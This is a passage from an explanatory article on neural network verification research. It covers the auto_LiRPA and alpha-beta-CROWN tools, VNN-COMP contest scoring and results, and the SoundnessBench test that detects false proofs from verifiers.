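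The proofs also took less time, falling from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds for the drone with a known state and from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours for the drone with sensors. These times depended on starting the verifier with the pieces from training. When it started from the undivided box, it hadn't finished the sensor case after 12 hours.

These proofs are about a mathematical model of the drone, so the guarantee applies to a real drone only if the model is accurate. For the controllers with sensors, Yang and colleagues assumed that only the starting state was uncertain, so random sensor errors could also invalidate the guarantee. Shi and colleagues write that a proof may be impossible for systems with too many variables, and suggest splitting on neurons inside the network as a possible way to handle more.

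### Small networks and narrow conditions

The usual objection to this approach is that it works only for small networks and narrowly stated conditions. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) calls verification "suitable only for small-scale neural networks" and says researchers prefer testing and statistical methods for this reason.

Shi and his co-authors address the problem of size with faster methods and with networks trained to be easier to verify. Vorobyov and Ilyushin have since built on their software, auto_LiRPA, to handle larger networks. They completed a proof for an image classifier with about 3.8 million parameters (adjustable numbers). They also computed limits for a test network with more than a billion parameters, although it had only one hidden layer and they used it to measure memory use. A network's weights and the coefficients of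 its linear limits normally have to fit in the memory of a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided both between two processors, which halved the memory that each needed.

However, the parameter count can be misleading, because depth, the type of operation and the size of the input set can all matter more. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 18 problems about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some allow only a single pixel to change. The contest's two vision transformers have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and at most three layers, because their designers shrank them to make verification possible.

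Progress on language has been slower. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still covers only encoders, transformers that can classify a sentence, and not the decoders that chatbots use to write text. Llama-3-8B, the chat model in the PiKa experiments, has roughly 100,000 times as many parameters as the contest's vision transformers.

The part of the objection about narrow conditions is easier to answer, because verifiers have proved things engineers want to know about the power network and the controllers. A proof that a controller is stable covers a whole region of states, and a small network is often enough for such a controller. But this doesn't help with chatbots, because nobody has a formula for whether an answer is harmful.

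## The alpha-beta-CROWN team and tests of verifiers

Much of Shi's work on bound propagation went into alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier that researchers at several universities built under Huan Zhang's leadership. Its contest results are the best independent evidence that these methods work, but Shi shares credit for those results with a large group.

### The collaboration with Huan Zhang

After the 2020 transformer paper, his first with Shi, Zhang left UCLA. He was at Carnegie Mellon University by July 2021 and at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign by October 2024. The two kept working together through both moves. Zhang co-authored eight papers on Shi's publication list, not counting a workshop version of GenBaB, and these include most of Shi's work on proofs.

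The team began building the verifier in 2020, according to the University of Illinois news article *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024). Its 2021 contest team had nine members at four universities: Zhang and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon; Kaidi Xu and Xue Lin at Northeastern; Shiqi Wang and Suman Jana at Columbia; and Shi, Yihan Wang and Hsieh at UCLA. By 2025 every member of the contest team was at Illinois.

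Shi is an equal first author of the papers on two of the program's main parts: auto_LiRPA, which computes the limits, and GenBaB, which extends splitting to curved functions. Three other parts come from papers that don't list him:

- Alpha-CROWN (2021) adjusts the slopes of the linear limits step by step to make the final bound as tight as possible.
- Beta-CROWN (2021) feeds each split back into the limits, so that once the verifier has assumed a neuron is positive, for example, the bound makes use of that.
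- GCP-CROWN (2022) adds cutting planes, which are extra linear conditions that rule out combinations of neuron values the real network can't produce.

All three build on CROWN, a method for computing linear bounds that Zhang, Hsieh and others published in 2018. Shi therefore helped write the library underneath the verifier and later widened the range of networks it could split, while others designed much of what made it fast on ReLU networks. GenBaB appears in a September 2023 entry in the project's README, in Verified-Intelligence's *auto_LiRPA* (2020), so it probably had little to do with the first two contest wins. The README, which the team has updated since 2020, lists 25 current and past developers but not who wrote which code.

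### How the contest works

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. Its organisers call it a "friendly competition" and also use it to get researchers to adopt common file formats and test problems.

Each problem consists of a network, a condition to prove and a time limit. Related problems form a benchmark, whose time limits should add up to no more than six hours. That allows six problems of an hour each, or 100 of 3.6 minutes. The organisers run all the programs themselves, on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give the points for each problem:

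- 10 for a correct proof or a valid counterexample
- 0 for running out of time, crashing or giving no conclusion
- −150 for a wrong answer

One wrong answer cancels out 15 right ones, so guessing pays only if the program is right more than 93.75% of the time. The program with the most points on a benchmark gets a score of 100, and the others get a proportionate share:

benchmark score = 100 × (program's points) / (best program's points)

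The final score is the sum over all benchmarks. A benchmark of 12 problems therefore counts as much as one of 1,080.

The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If one program reports a proof and another reports a violation, the program reporting the violation has to supply an input that breaks the condition, and the organisers run the network on that input to check. A false proof can still earn 10 points if nobody finds a counterexample.

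Rounding errors are another problem. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a tiny amount, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could in principle both count as correct. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to be exactly within its limits. A program no longer loses points for a tiny miss on the output side, but a counterexample with such a miss can't be used to overturn another program's proof.

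### Six wins

In 2021 alpha-beta-CROWN had the highest total score at VNN-COMP, ahead of 11 other verifiers. It also won five individual categories, according to the certificate from VNN-COMP (2021), which lists Shi fourth among nine team members. The team won again in 2022 and 2023. In 2024, as Wyllie reports, it beat seven other teams and, for the first time, won all 21 benchmarks. It won again in 2025, when seven programs completed the contest.

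In 2026 it came first in both tracks. The regular track has the benchmarks that at least half of the entrants voted to include, and the extended track has the rest. The table shows five of the 13 programs. The last two columns cover the regular track, which had 3,373 problems.

| Program | Regular score (maximum 2,400) | Extended score (maximum 600) | Problems solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
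|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 600.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 574.0 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 478.0 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | – | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | – | 1,551 | 14 |

Vibecheck came within 3% of the winner's regular score. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Bak helps organise the contest and has written verifiers before, and Vibecheck adjusts slopes in the style of alpha-CROWN, so the two had plenty of published work to draw on. Still, the result suggests that years of accumulated code give a team less of an advantage than they used to.

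SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that searches for a counterexample and then tries the bounds auto_LiRPA computes, without splitting. It solved about half as many problems as the winner. NeuralSAT also uses auto_LiRPA, so the library contributes to the results of rival programs.

Shi's involvement in the contest has declined. In 2025 the team thanked him for working on the verifier that year, though he had not worked directly on the contest problems. The README lists him as a current developer but not as a member of the 2025 contest team. In 2026 he was neither on the team nor in its acknowledgements. His own page, *Software*, lists the tool's wins only from 2021 to 2024.

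### Use outside the contest

The organisers run all the programs on the same problems, so a win is good evidence that a verifier is better than its rivals at those problems, but weaker evidence of how it would do on other networks.

One reason is that entrants help choose the problems. Alpha-beta-CROWN's developers proposed several benchmarks, including two based on Shi's research. One uses small vision transformers, and the other uses a drone controller trained with CT-BaB. As in the GenBaB experiments, the team removed the easy transformer cases and most of those that an attack could break. The remaining cases are useful for testing progress, but the percentage solved is a poor measure of how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary images. Alpha-beta-CROWN has also done well on benchmarks proposed by other teams.

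Entrants can also tune their programs' settings for each benchmark, which takes expertise that most users don't have. Ladner and colleagues suggest reducing this tuning in future contests.

The scores are relative, so they don't show how many cases verifiers still can't solve. For a new benchmark in 2026, Konstantin Kaulen ran alpha-beta-CROWN on six image classifiers that had already been through certified training. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per case, it timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 cases, or about 5%. On the worst of the six networks, it timed out on 1,433 cases, or 14.33%.

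Some engineers seem interested in the verifier, however. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* describes an interface, available since release R2026a, that lets users run the verifier from the company's Deep Learning Toolbox. Engineers can now try it in software they already use, which probably matters more for adoption than another contest win. The example checks networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. But it is a VNN-COMP benchmark, with networks of only 300 neurons and five inputs, and doesn't show that anyone has used the verifier to approve a real aircraft system. MathWorks also has financial ties to both the team and the contest, since it gave the auto_LiRPA project a research award and helped pay for the 2026 contest's computing.

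Zhang's group has also written a guide for control engineers, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). It explains how to use the program to calculate bounds on a system's next state, prove that the system is stable, or search for the best sequence of actions. Shi isn't an author, but the guide relies on auto_LiRPA and covers certified training for controllers.

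### Why a false proof is hard to catch

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. When a verifier reports a proof, it may have ruled out billions of inputs through a long calculation, but the user usually sees only the word "verified". Other verifiers may be unable to finish the same problem, and failing to find a counterexample doesn't show that none exists.

In the 2023 contest, no entrant found a counterexample for any of the vision transformer problems that alpha-beta-CROWN's team had proposed. Another verifier, Marabou, reported all of them as proved, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an outside program that Marabou used.

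*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers for such errors. It uses networks trained to have mistakes in known places, then checks whether any verifier claims to prove that those mistakes aren't there. Shi is the last author, and the paper appeared in the journal TMLR in 2025.

The networks are small and classify random data into two classes. For each network, Zhou and colleagues chose ten inputs and picked a point near the edge of the allowed region around each one. They trained the network to give the wrong answer at that point and the right answer everywhere else that an attack program looked. These aims conflict, because correcting the network around the planted point tends to correct the point as well. Two techniques helped:

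1. At the planted point, the training only pushes the wrong class to score 0.01 higher than the right one. A larger margin would make the mistake easier for an attack to find.
2. The network trains on the attacks from the last 300 rounds, and not just the newest ones. Otherwise, fixing one weak spot keeps reopening others.

The small margin and the use of older attacks in training were both necessary. In a test on one type of network, training with the margin left an average of 5.8 to 10 hidden counterexamples out of ten, compared with at most 1.2 without it. Training on only the newest attacks left none.

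Zhou and colleagues then ran much stronger attacks on the finished networks, including one restarted 1,000 times with 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted point that an attack exposed. Of 260 points in 26 networks, 206 remained. They mixed in 260 ordinary cases without planted mistakes so that a developer couldn't assume every proof was false.

### Which verifiers failed

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, including two versions of Marabou. Three programs reported false proofs:

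| Verifier | False proofs, out of 206 cases | Type of network | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 10 | average pooling | bug in auto_LiRPA, since fixed |
| NeuralSAT | 10 | average pooling | the same bug, since fixed |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh and vision transformer | unknown |

The counts for alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT are for splitting on neurons. When they split on the input instead, alpha-beta-CROWN gave seven false proofs and NeuralSAT gave four. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, but neither could handle the vision transformers.

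The bug was in auto_LiRPA, the library that Shi had helped write. Average pooling slides a small window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their average. The library assumed that the window always moved by its own width, so that windows never overlapped. When they did, it calculated the wrong limits without warning. The bug didn't contradict the proof in the auto_LiRPA paper, which assumes that each operation's rule is correct. The library's developers fixed it using test cases from Zhou and colleagues, and both verifiers adopted the fix.

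Marabou's developers suspected a problem with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but nobody had found the exact cause. Marabou's 2024 version gave no false proofs on the tanh networks. It couldn't run the transformers, so the test can't show whether the problem was fixed for them.

The shared bug also shows why agreement between verifiers can be misleading. Proofs from alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT are not two independent checks, because both verifiers can repeat the same mistake in auto_LiRPA.

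Passing SoundnessBench doesn't show that a verifier is sound. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large an error had to be before the test caught it. In one experiment, they made the verifiers randomly skip some of the smaller problems created by splitting. On the four networks they tried, no false proof appeared until the verifiers skipped at least 38% of these problems. The networks are small but still hard to verify, so a faulty verifier often runs out of time before it can report a false proof.

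The contest now includes a version of SoundnessBench, with two networks and 60 problems in 2026. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed it, so a clean result is more informative about the other entrants than about alpha-beta-CROWN. Another benchmark uses networks converted from logic puzzles with known answers.

A more thorough solution is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. Some verifiers can already do this, and Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require it of every entrant.
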